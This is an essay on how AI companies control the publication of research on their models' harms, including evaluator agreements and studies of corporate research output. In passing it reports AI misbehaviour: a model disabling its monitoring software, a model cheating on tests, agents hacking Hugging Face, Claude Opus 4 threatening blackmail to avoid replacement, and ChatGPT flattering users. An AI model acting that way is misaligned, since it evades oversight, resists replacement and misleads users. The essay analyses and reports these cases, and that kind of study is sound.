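Suppose a safety researcher at a frontier lab in San Francisco tests an unreleased model and finds that it switches off the software monitoring it in three of 100 runs. She thinks the model could carry out a devastating cyberattack without anyone noticing. She writes a paper that describes the model's design, compares the model with earlier versions and includes transcripts of the three runs. Her company refuses to clear the paper for publication.

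Under SB 53, a researcher can probably take her evidence to the attorney general, and the company may not punish her for it. But the company can dismiss her if she posts her paper online, because the public is not on the act's list of recipients and the paper contains confidential information. The attorney general might investigate without publishing anything, and then other scientists could not check her methods or look for the same behaviour in other models.

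Suppose instead she finds that the company's chatbot gives worse medical advice in Persian than in English. The finding is useful and may concern a real harm, but it is hard to describe as a catastrophic risk, so SB 53 would not protect even a report to the attorney general. A British researcher with the same result might be able to report it as a danger to health, but she would have no right to make her employer release the paper.

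Most of the disputed research described earlier, including the parrots paper, the recommender paper and the work of OpenAI's economists, resembles the second finding more than the first. None of these reported a crime or a specific danger that a regulator could act on immediately. Whistleblower law can protect researchers in an emergency, but most research on AI's harms doesn't involve one.

### Negotiations over evaluators' reports

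Companies also review the work of people they don't employ. Outside evaluators need access to a company's models, and sometimes its internal records, and usually sign a non-disclosure agreement to get it.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that both still held this position on 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

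Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. This precaution is understandable, but it gives Anthropic more control over new evaluators than over those it has already worked with. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

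OpenAI's position gives evaluators more independence, but much depends on who decides what is confidential. A contract that Reuters saw could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If nearly everything the evaluator learns is confidential, the right to redact a report can give a company almost as much control as the right to approve it.

### What companies changed in METR's reports

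METR has disclosed more about these arrangements than most evaluators have, including details that make its work look less independent. Its terms have varied considerably between projects.

In 2025, METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether someone could retrain gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, for dangerous uses. One of METR's 17 recommendations was that OpenAI set out clear criteria for deciding when a model has "High" capability. METR (2025) disclosed that its post about the review needed OpenAI's approval and that OpenAI had asked for one material cut. In discussing the criteria, METR had mentioned differences between the published version of OpenAI's paper and an early draft, which OpenAI considered confidential. Readers therefore know that the two versions differed in some way relevant to the criteria, but don't know what the differences were. METR still reported that OpenAI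 had not published clear criteria and had declined to share its internal thresholds.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) wrote that it had an informal understanding that the teams were checking for confidential information rather than approving conclusions, and that it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of their review. The post still reported that METR had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. But METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

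METR got better terms for a broader study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, none of the four had the right to approve the public report. Each could still redact or anonymise information about itself, or leave the project silently before approving the release of any of that information. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims, which it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and trying not to invite comparisons between the companies. It said its need for good relationships with them had affected such decisions.

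This is self-censorship, and METR is unusually frank about it. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, as its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states, but it does accept access to models and free use of them. Of the 15 model evaluations listed there, it carried out 12 in partnership with developers. The other three covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download.

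For the report on the Hugging Face hack in August 2026, OpenAI redacted non-public information. METR and Redwood Research also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, according to Reuters. They wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. Carlini had complained about changes to tone at Google, but his readers learned of them from a leaked email, whereas METR and Redwood disclosed theirs.

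METR and Redwood had less freedom to do so in a pilot project that ran from 21 July to 11 August, in which each sent a researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Much of the missing detail probably concerned ways around the monitoring system, which would be dangerous to publish while they still worked. But readers can't allow for missing information unless they are told that something is missing.

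Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its own risk report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An evaluator who has read both can tell the public whether the redacted passages matter without revealing what they contain.

### The November agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for embedded evaluations, in which evaluators' staff work inside the company. Apollo published the clearest terms, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

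The terms are stricter about conversations. If an engineer tells Apollo that a safety test did not work, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers so. This protects OpenAI from having a casual remark reported as fact. Transluce has less freedom because it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

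The three researchers OpenAI had fired criticised the agreements as a retreat from chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. They argued that the agreements make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. thezvi agrees that the agreements fall short of the promise, because the projects are short and evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages. But he thinks they are much better than nothing.

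### The case for protecting model designs

A rival could copy a model's internal design, so companies have good reason to keep it out of evaluators' reports. Evaluators work with several companies, and their staff change jobs. Greenblatt, for example, moved from Redwood to METR in 2026. Hackers also target evaluators. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models from it earlier that year and later probed its infrastructure, though it believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

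Safety can also be an argument for secrecy. After The Information's article about Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said he was worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. If a technique makes models both more powerful and harder to monitor, describing it publicly could encourage other companies to adopt it.

METR partly agrees with the companies, and considers it very reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental disclosures of intellectual property. It also takes its own precautions. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. Such precautions reduce the risk of leaks without giving a company any control over an evaluator's conclusions.

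Even so, a ban on discussing designs can keep evaluators from learning whether a design makes a model harder to monitor, which they need to know. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" and told its employees to share information with them, but made an exception for "model architectures" because of the risk of leaks, The Wall Street Journal reported. Yet Korbak, Balesni and Wang worried that some architectures would make models harder to monitor. An evaluator could often report how much of its reasoning a model writes down without explaining the design responsible, but only if the company let the evaluator measure it.

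## What the companies' published research shows

Anyone can count and classify the papers that companies release, so this evidence does not depend on leaks or former employees' memories. A count can show what company researchers write about and how that compares with university research, but it leaves out any work that internal review stopped.

### How selective publication misleads

Suppose a company's researchers finish 100 papers about its products in a year, and 30 of them reach unfavourable conclusions. Reviewers stop 10 of those 30 and clear the rest. The company then publishes 90 papers, of which 20 are unfavourable, so the unfavourable share falls from 30% to 22%. Even if all 90 papers are accurate, someone who reads them all will think too well of the products. They will have no way of noticing, because the public record would be the same if the company had written only those 90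 papers and released them all.

Self-censorship makes the distortion worse. If the researchers had also abandoned 10 of the unfavourable projects because they expected a refusal, the company would have published 80 papers, 10 of them unfavourable, or 12.5%. Reviewers would still have refused only 10 papers, so even an accurate count of refusals would cover only half of the 20 missing unfavourable results.

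A company could reduce the problem without releasing any refused papers by publishing how many papers entered review and how many were approved. If 100 papers entered review and 90 were approved, 20 of them unfavourable, readers could calculate that between 20% and 30% of all the finished papers were unfavourable. The share would be 20% if reviewers stopped only favourable papers and 30% if they stopped only unfavourable ones.

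Researchers can also select results within a study through their choice of statistical test. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to a Meta paper on well-being in which a benefit counted as significant if chance alone would produce such a result less than 10% of the time. Meta's researchers and their collaborators used a stricter test in joint studies of the 2020 American election, which looked for possible harms. One study found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who stopped using the platform. The probability of getting such a result by chance was 1.5%, or 7.6% after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. They did not treat the result as significant, though it would have passed the test in the well-being paper. The correction was good practice, since a study that tests many outcomes will find some differences by chance. The problem is the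 lax test for benefits, but one paper does not establish that Meta had a policy of using it.

Direct evidence of buried research usually requires a leak. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite four Meta employees who claimed that the company hid research on risks to children in virtual reality, and who gave the US Congress internal documents to support the claim. They said that Meta had deleted evidence of harm and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions would have protected the privacy of minors.

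### Counting papers by subject

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), an early and influential attempt to measure corporate influence, counted sponsors and organisers instead of papers. It compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. Google had sponsored all three editions held by then of FAccT, a leading conference on the social effects of technology, and Microsoft and Facebook had each sponsored two. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, all but one of the ethics workshops held from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent tie to a large technology company. These funding and personal ties are not evidence of how a company reviews its own employees' papers. Abdalla and Abdalla accepted that they could not prove an intention to influence academics.

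*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed et al., 2024) covers a much larger group of 519 companies that published AI research between 2010 and 2022. Only 34.5% of them had produced even one paper on AI's ethical, social or legal side. The companies' papers on these subjects covered a narrower and more technical range of topics than academic papers did. Leading AI companies also published significantly less on these subjects than leading universities did.

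How much a company publishes is a poor measure of how strictly it reviews papers, though. Google had the best-documented disputes over review of any company, yet by Dean's account it also produced a great deal of research on responsible AI. A company that employs nobody to study harm will have neither papers on the subject nor disputes over them. The data also end in 2022, before the commercial race that followed ChatGPT and the stricter rules at DeepMind.

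Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared companies directly with universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability, with the help of an OpenAI model. They divided credit for each paper by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

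By this measure, 16% of the companies' papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities' papers. The companies' most cited safety work concerned testing before release and alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developer intends. Research on ethics and bias was far more prominent at universities.

Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight high-risk areas. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. These overall figures are close, but the results vary more from area to area. The table shows matching papers as a share of each group's total output.

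| Area | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Audits and disclosure | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Factual and coding errors | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Copyright | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Relative to their total output, companies wrote about a third as much as universities on misinformation but twice as much on factual and coding errors. Customers notice those errors and may stop paying because of them, so a company has a commercial reason to study them and perhaps to publish the results. Misinformation mostly hurts people who are not the company's customers. The copyright figures rest on about five papers in total, too few to support any comparison. Among the roughly 22 papers on behaviour,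 Strauss and colleagues found none on addiction or on relationships between people and chatbots.

Keyword searches are imprecise. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers counted as safety research, so most of the others presumably described uses of AI in hospitals and banks rather than its dangers there. Strauss and colleagues covered papers and research posts but left out system cards, the reports in which companies describe a new model's tests and risks. System cards are one of the main places where companies admit faults. The study also did not collect papers from Meta's website.

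They also noticed that the number of papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. This fits what DeepMind's scientists later told the Financial Times about stricter vetting, and the paper counts, unlike the scientists' account, do not depend on anonymous sources. But DeepMind was also shifting from research to building Gemini, which would have left its staff less time to write papers.

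### Which safety problems companies choose

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* classified 80 papers published by the three main frontier labs from January 2022 to July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving the human feedback that developers use to train models. Another 19 concerned mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what a model is doing from its internal calculations. Ten covered robustness to unusual inputs, and nine covered tests for dangerous capabilities. In one, researchers deliberately produced deception or similar behaviour in a model to study it. None covered the dangers of several AI systems interacting or ways to restrain a model that its developer cannot trust.

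The map's explanation is that companies have three incentives to do safety research: it can improve their reputation, help them comply with regulation and make their products more useful. Training with human feedback does all three. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to insult a customer. Companies gain much less from research on how AI systems interact, so governments, universities and philanthropists might have to pay for it, according to the map.

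This supports the idea that companies choose safety topics partly for commercial reasons. It is weaker evidence that they avoid embarrassing topics, because the map excluded research on systems already in use, where most of the embarrassment would arise. An early version of the map also missed relevant papers because of a coding error, which was later corrected. The gaps have since narrowed. In 2026, for example, OpenAI had outsiders look for weaknesses in its system for monitoring its own agents, which is work on restraining untrusted models.

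### Universities neglect many of the same subjects

Universities, which have no comparable publication review, have left some of the same gaps in research as companies, which suggests that review is not the main reason for those gaps. Strauss and colleagues had two AI models sort the papers on testing and evaluation. Only about 15% to 35% dealt substantially with systems in use, and the share was roughly the same for companies and universities.

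Two studies from 2026 found that research across the field is similarly narrow. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 2,182 AI safety papers and 4,226 AI ethics papers that conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers, but only 0.8% of them drew on deployed systems. Of 254 papers focused on race, more than half appeared at three specialist conferences that publish 2.5% of all the papers in the study. The four main machine learning conferences, where most safety research appears, published 30 of them.

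*Brainrot* (2026) counted over 2,000 safety papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, about 12% of the total, and argued that the field overlooks the risk that people become addicted to AI or lose skills by relying on it. That share is almost twice what *Whose Safety?* reported for the same year. The two studies covered different conferences and probably defined "safety" differently, so neither percentage is a definitive measure of the field's size.

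Neither study separates company papers from university papers in its main counts, so the two cannot show whether companies are worse. They do show that a subject can be missing from the literature even when no reviewer has banned it. Academics depend on companies' data to study deployed products, and conferences reward technical results. Strauss and colleagues also blame a school of thought focused on existential risk, which they say spread from company labs to universities. They disclose that their own project received money from three philanthropic foundations, and funders' preferences can also shape what critics of the industry study.

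*Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) describes an earlier analysis of 10,000 papers from three conferences between 2015 and 2019. That analysis searched for words about social impact and found no significant difference between company and academic papers, though a paper can use such words without reporting a harm. Färber and Tampakis found that papers with company authors receive more citations and more attention online, so any slant in company research reaches more readers than a count of papers would suggest.

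Company papers can also be harder to check. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues took a random sample of 100 papers from a 2022 language-processing conference and found public code for 94% of the academic papers and 75% of those with an industry author. The difference matters because outsiders who can rerun an experiment depend less on the company's description of it. Only three papers in the sample were about ethics, two academic and one from industry, far too few to compare the two groups on that subject.

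### What companies report about a new model

Companies now publish much of what they know about their models in system cards and similar reports, not in journals. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared 186 release-time reports from developers with 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They checked whether each source covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

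Developers' reporting on these subjects was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and the environment was declining. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. Their work partly makes up for the gaps in the companies' reporting, since anyone with access to a chatbot can test whether it treats two groups differently. But outsiders cannot measure what a developer pays its data workers or how much electricity it used in training.

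Reuel and colleagues also interviewed developers, who said that such disclosures got low priority unless they helped sell the product or the law required them. The study excluded joint reports with evaluators such as METR because those reports covered other subjects, including biological weapons. A company could therefore do badly in the study and still publish a great deal about catastrophic risk.

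Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may come from changes to the index, which had new questions and new companies, including Chinese ones. But some companies did become more secretive. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but stopped in 2025.

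Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people used their models and what effects that use had. Most published results of capability and risk tests, though often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI finished in the middle of the ranking. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose far more than the frontier labs do and stay in business. However, IBM sells mainly to other firms and may have less to fear from disclosure.

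### Serious faults that companies have reported

The frontier labs have also published findings that a reviewer concerned only with the company's image would have removed. In May 2025, on the day Claude Opus 4 went on sale, Anthropic published a system card describing a test in which the model worked as an assistant at an invented company. The model read emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it with another AI system and that he was having an affair. In one version, the emails added that the replacement was more capable and shared Claude's values. Claude threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of those runs. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the figure does not show how often Claude would do this in a real office.

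Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than its predecessor on two automated safety tests, by 4.1% for written prompts and 9.6% for prompts with images. The finding was less dramatic than the blackmail result, but reporting it was in one respect more candid, because Google was telling customers that a newer product was less safe by these measures than an older one.

An update in April 2025 led ChatGPT to flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days. In May, the company said publicly that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had released the update anyway because other tests looked good and users in a trial liked the new version. It called this the wrong decision. It also said that training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened a safeguard against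 flattery.

In 2026 OpenAI also let METR publish unflattering findings, including GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in tests and the agents' hack of Hugging Face.

These cases show that company review does not remove everything unfavourable. A company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product, so these findings are more believable than its claims of success. But companies can gain from publishing them. A frightening test result can make a lab look responsible and its model look powerful, and the map of safety research lists reputation among the reasons to do such work. Some faults would have become public anyway. ChatGPT's users could see the flattery for themselves, and Hugging Face had no obligation to keep quiet about an attack on its systems.

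The worked example also applies to these disclosures. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what share of its alarming tests the company described, so even a long list of admitted faults may still be incomplete.

### How far the candour extends

Most of these admissions concern model behavior, such as blackmail, cheating, flattery or breaking into computers. Companies have been less forthcoming about harms from how they make money, how they treat workers, or how their products affect people over months of use.

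The flattery episode is a partial exception, because it involved a product with hundreds of millions of users and a commercial choice about what to reward. In October 2025 OpenAI went further and estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With about 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. The statistic is unflattering, but OpenAI released it in an announcement that a newer version of ChatGPT handled such conversations better, two months after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company. It did not release data that would let outsiders repeat the estimate or find out whether long use of ChatGPT had made any of these people worse.

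Anthropic has published reports on criminals who used Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of political bots. Strauss and colleagues object that Anthropic has not accompanied these reports with enough research on safeguards for models in use. They also object that companies' occasional disclosures concentrate on malicious users and ignore equivalent harm from ordinary commercial use. A report about fraudsters describes outsiders abusing the company's product and the company trying to stop them, whereas a study of whether a chatbot keeps lonely people talking for longer than is good for them could find fault with the company's own design.

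The record on jobs is mixed. Anthropic's Economic Index uses conversations with Claude to show which kinds of work people use it for. Such data can indicate which occupations AI might change, but not how many people have lost their jobs, because a chatbot company's logs don't show that. OpenAI has published research on how much time its users save, while its former economists' complaint concerned unfavorable findings. An outsider can't settle that dispute by counting published papers, because a study that OpenAI refused to release and one that its economists lacked the data to write would both be missing.

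Business practice is the least documented area. Strauss and colleagues found about two company papers on copyright in more than five years, at a time when AI developers faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits. Lawyers would advise any defendant against publishing such work, whatever it found. Developers also seldom report the pay and working conditions of the people who label data or moderate content, although these raise fewer legal or security problems than a model's design does. The interviews by Reuel and colleagues suggest that developers don't report them because few buyers ask. If so, the lack of papers on the subject would be due to managers not assigning the work rather than reviewers blocking it.

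## What surveys and economic studies say about giving up freedom to publish

Economists have measured how much pay scientists give up for the freedom to publish, and health researchers have surveyed their colleagues about funders who try to suppress findings. The disputes at AI companies give only a rough indication of how much pay researchers give up or how common suppression is. Most of the studies cover biology, public health or ecology, so their relevance to AI depends on how similar those jobs and funders are to those at AI laboratories.

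### What biologists pay for freedom

Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) estimates how much pay scientists give up for the freedom to publish by comparing offers that different employers made to the same person, which holds ability constant. Comparing the average pay of scientists who may publish with that of scientists who may not would be misleading. Employers compete for the ablest scientists with both money and freedom, so it can look as if scientists give up no pay for freedom.

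According to *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Williams, 2015), Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral fellowship at a leading university or medical centre and looking for a long-term job. His main sample was small, with 164 offers to 66 people. For each offer he recorded the salary, whether the employer let researchers publish, how strongly it rewarded them for publishing, and whether they could continue their postdoctoral projects.

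When Stern compared job offers without accounting for who received them, the more science-oriented jobs paid slightly more, though the difference could have been chance. When he compared offers to the same person, they paid about 17% less (−0.19 on a logarithmic scale). A biologist with an offer of $100,000 from a company that restricted her research could expect about $83,000 from one that did not. The difference remained when Stern left out university jobs, so it does not simply reflect low academic salaries. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, put the difference that Stern found at 20–30%.

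These biologists may have valued freedom more than Stern's estimate suggests. A company can gain from letting its scientists publish, for example because they keep up with outside research, and the scientists may bargain for part of that gain. If a biologist would accept 25% less pay in return for freedom, but bargains back 5% because her publishing benefits the company, Stern would observe a discount of 20%. Aghion and colleagues add that his method only covers people who would consider jobs both with and without restrictions. Someone who would never work under restrictions doesn't collect offers from restrictive companies, so the data don't show how much she values freedom.

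The biologists' reasons for accepting lower salaries are also unclear. They may have valued science for its own sake, but Williams notes that they may instead have wanted publications to show future employers, which would make the lower salary partly an investment in later pay.

The estimate is only a rough guide to AI, because a salary agreed at hiring doesn't compensate for later restrictions that the researcher didn't foresee. A biologist choosing between two offers could ask what each employer allowed. But researchers who joined Google before June 2020 could not have bargained over its sensitive topics review, which did not yet exist, and DeepMind also tightened its rules for scientists it already employed.

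Stern also measured an employer's general attitude to publishing. Google was generous by that standard in 2020, the year it tried to stop the parrots paper. Stern's 20% figure doesn't show whether AI researchers would give up more salary for the right to publish ordinary technical papers or for the right to publish criticism.

### What PhDs say they would charge

People also vary widely around the average. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, studied over 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for jobs. Some would not give up publishing at virtually any price, but more than a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for free.

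In *The Price of Silence*, an earlier study, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need to accept a research job in industry. The jobs differed only in whether the firm allowed publishing. Someone who would accept $90,000 with publishing and $100,000 without it puts a price of $10,000 on being allowed to publish. These choices were hypothetical, whereas Stern's biologists had real offers. But a survey can measure each person's price, including the prices of people who would never apply for a restrictive job.

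In the larger study, people asked for more pay to give up publishing if they cared about recognition from other scientists or about contributing to society, and for less if they cared about money. People who rated their own ability highly or had trained at top institutions also asked for more, and they expected higher salaries than other candidates even in jobs that allowed publishing.

In *The Price of Silence*, people who valued papers mainly for their careers wanted less compensation for giving up the freedom to publish than those who published to advance knowledge. That makes sense because a higher salary can replace a career benefit more easily than a contribution to science. Some of the life scientists seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

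Because of these differences, a company may be able to hire researchers who will give up publishing for little or no extra pay. Suppose 100 researchers are looking for work, and 40 would give up publishing for free while the other 60 would each want an extra $30,000. The average across all 100 is $18,000, but a company with 30 jobs that don't allow publishing can fill them without paying anything extra, provided it can find researchers among the 40. If it has 50 such jobs, it has to pay the extra $30,000 to at least 10 people.

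Researchers partly sort themselves between universities and industry. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that PhD students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science than those who preferred universities, and cared more about salary and access to resources. Access to resources probably attracts researchers especially strongly in AI, where a safety researcher may accept publication review in order to study unreleased models. *A revealed preference analysis of PhD students’ choices over employment outcomes* found that PhDs from two major European universities valued jobs at highly ranked universities and at research-intensive companies equally. The study inferred this by comparing the jobs PhDs took in years with many graduates and years with few, on the assumption that PhDs are less likely to get the most desirable jobs when there is more competition.

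This part of the research probably applies well to AI, because it depends on people having different tastes and choosing jobs to match. It is another reason not to treat a lack of public complaints as evidence of lenient review, since the staff who remain at a company may not mind restrictions. Some AI researchers do mind them. Kokotajlo risked his equity by refusing OpenAI's exit agreement, though its terms were not aimed at research papers.

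Sauermann and Roach point out that a company that recruits people who don't care about publishing may end up with weaker scientists. That gives it a commercial reason to allow some papers. But the extra pay a scientist would want for giving up publishing covers only her own loss. If she discovers that a chatbot harms some of its users and keeps quiet, the public loses just as much whether she would do so for no extra pay or only for a large sum.

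### Why control tightens near a product

Aghion and colleagues build on Stern's result to model when an employer or funder should let scientists choose their own work. They compare universities, which they treat as promising scientists that freedom, with companies, which cannot credibly promise it.

In the model, a scientist can follow a practical line of work, which might lead to a product, or an alternative that does nothing for the product. She finds out which she prefers only after she has taken the job and studied the problem. The comparison uses four quantities:

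- *a* is the chance that she prefers the practical line anyway.
- *p* is the chance that the practical line succeeds.
- *V* is the value of success to the payer.
- *z* is the extra pay she would want if she knew she would have to do the work she likes less.

A company that always insists on the practical line will overrule her with probability 1 − *a*, so it must offer her (1 − *a*)*z* on top of normal pay. In return, it gets practical work when she would have chosen the alternative, which is worth (1 − *a*)*pV*. Control is better if this gain exceeds the extra pay. Both contain 1 − *a*, so the condition reduces to *pV* > *z*.

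Suppose *a* is 0.5, *p* is 0.1 and *z* is 40, which makes the extra pay 20. The table leaves out normal pay because it is the same under both arrangements.

| | Success worth 200 | Success worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value if the scientist is free, *apV* | 10 | 50 |
| Expected value if the company decides, *pV* | 20 | 100 |
| Extra pay for accepting control | 20 | 20 |
| Value of control after the extra pay | 0 | 80 |
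| Better arrangement for the payer | Freedom | Control |

The scientist's dislike of being overruled is the same in both columns. Control is the better choice in the second column only because her detours cost the payer five times as much as in the first.

The same arithmetic applies to different stages of one project. Suppose a product worth 1,000 needs two more successes. At the final stage the company takes control and expects a return of 80, ignoring normal pay. Success at the stage before is therefore worth 80, because it only earns a chance to attempt the final stage. A free scientist at that earlier stage has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.1 × 80, or 4. Controlling her would yield 8 but cost 20 in extra pay, so the company does better to leave her free at the earlier stage and direct her at the final one.

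Aghion and colleagues give the example of a drug worth $10 billion that has to pass ten stages. At the last stage, a scientist's salary is trivial compared with the drug's value. After the first stage, there may be only a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing the rest, so success at that stage is worth about $10 million. Whether a scientist costs $200,000 or $100,000 a year therefore matters much more at the first stage.

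Real companies are less strict than this, so another version of the model lets a manager overrule a scientist only after spending effort to understand the project. Managers spend more effort when the next step is worth more, which makes them more likely to overrule scientists on valuable work. Companies thus become "more authoritarian" as projects near completion. Aghion and colleagues mention that Google and 3M apparently gave some employees a day a week for their own research, but a company can still withdraw such freedom.

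Giving companies too much control too early can also reduce the amount of research. In one numerical example, a project with eight stages has a 7.8% chance of success if universities handle the first three. If companies take over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4%, mainly because they pay higher salaries and so hire fewer scientists. The example exaggerates the difference by setting academic pay at zero, which would let a university hire without limit.

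The alternative line of research may also be more valuable to society than to the company. Aghion and colleagues allow for detours that start new fields, and show that a company may ignore them because any payoff is too distant to justify the researchers' salaries. Research on harm can be such a detour. An engineer assigned to make a recommender system more engaging might prefer to study whether it spreads disinformation, which could be more useful to the public but not to her employer.

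The model examines who chooses the project and does not address who censors the results. It assumes that academics publish their findings unless they sell the idea to a company, and that a company can buy an idea on condition that its inventor keeps quiet. It doesn't cover a scientist who willingly does the project she was given and then reaches an unwelcome conclusion. To cover her case, the model would need to add a cost of publishing, such as lost sales or lawsuits, which the company would weigh against the extra pay needed to keep her quiet.

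The model fits the direction of events at Google DeepMind, which tightened its rules as its research became more commercially valuable, but the reported changes there mostly affected the release of papers. It more closely fits cases where managers never assign the work, such as the missing research on data workers' pay. AI companies also sell their systems while their researchers are still working out how those systems fail, so research on harm seldom has the long early period in which the model predicts freedom.

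Philanthropic grants only partly resemble the university in the model, because a foundation that funds a specific proposal has already made much of the choice that the model leaves to the scientist.

### How often funders try to suppress findings

Surveys of health researchers address censorship more directly. For *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) contacted researchers from 208 published trials of ways to improve diet, exercise and sexual health or to reduce smoking, drinking and drug use. Half replied. The survey asked each researcher whether funders had done any of seven things in connection with that trial, such as delaying the results until a more favourable time or asking for different conclusions.

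Of the 98 authors who answered these questions, 18 (18%) reported at least one such event. Nine said a funder had been reluctant to publish because it considered the results unfavourable. Six said a funder had asked them to alter their conclusions to suit its interests, and three had been asked not to report certain findings. McCrabb and colleagues did not establish whether "reluctance" meant blocking a paper or only complaining about it, so the 18 cases probably vary widely in seriousness.

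The rate would be 9% if none of the people who did not reply had experienced suppression, and 59% if all of them had. McCrabb and colleagues think 18% is too low, partly because they found participants through published trials and so missed anyone whose trial a funder had kept entirely unpublished. Reuters's comparison of three Google papers with their drafts has the same gap.

Most of the reports involved government funders. Suppression affected 28% of the trials that received money from agencies whose main job wasn't research, such as health departments and local councils, and 19% of those that received money from dedicated research agencies. A higher rate for the first group is plausible, because a department that runs a programme has a stake in whether it works, but the sample was small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

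No author with purely industry or philanthropic funding reported any suppression. Ross reports in *Government funders ‘suppressing health research’* that McCrabb had expected more complaints from industry-funded researchers and thought they might have experienced kinds of suppression that the survey did not ask about. A company that funds only scientists whose views already suit it, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe, would rarely need to ask for changes.

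Zero reports from a small group is also weak evidence that the true rate is zero. If ten of the authors had philanthropic funding, for instance, a true rate of 26% would produce no reports about one time in 20. The survey therefore doesn't show that foundations don't interfere with researchers. Accounts from AI safety grantees are more relevant to how AI funders behave.

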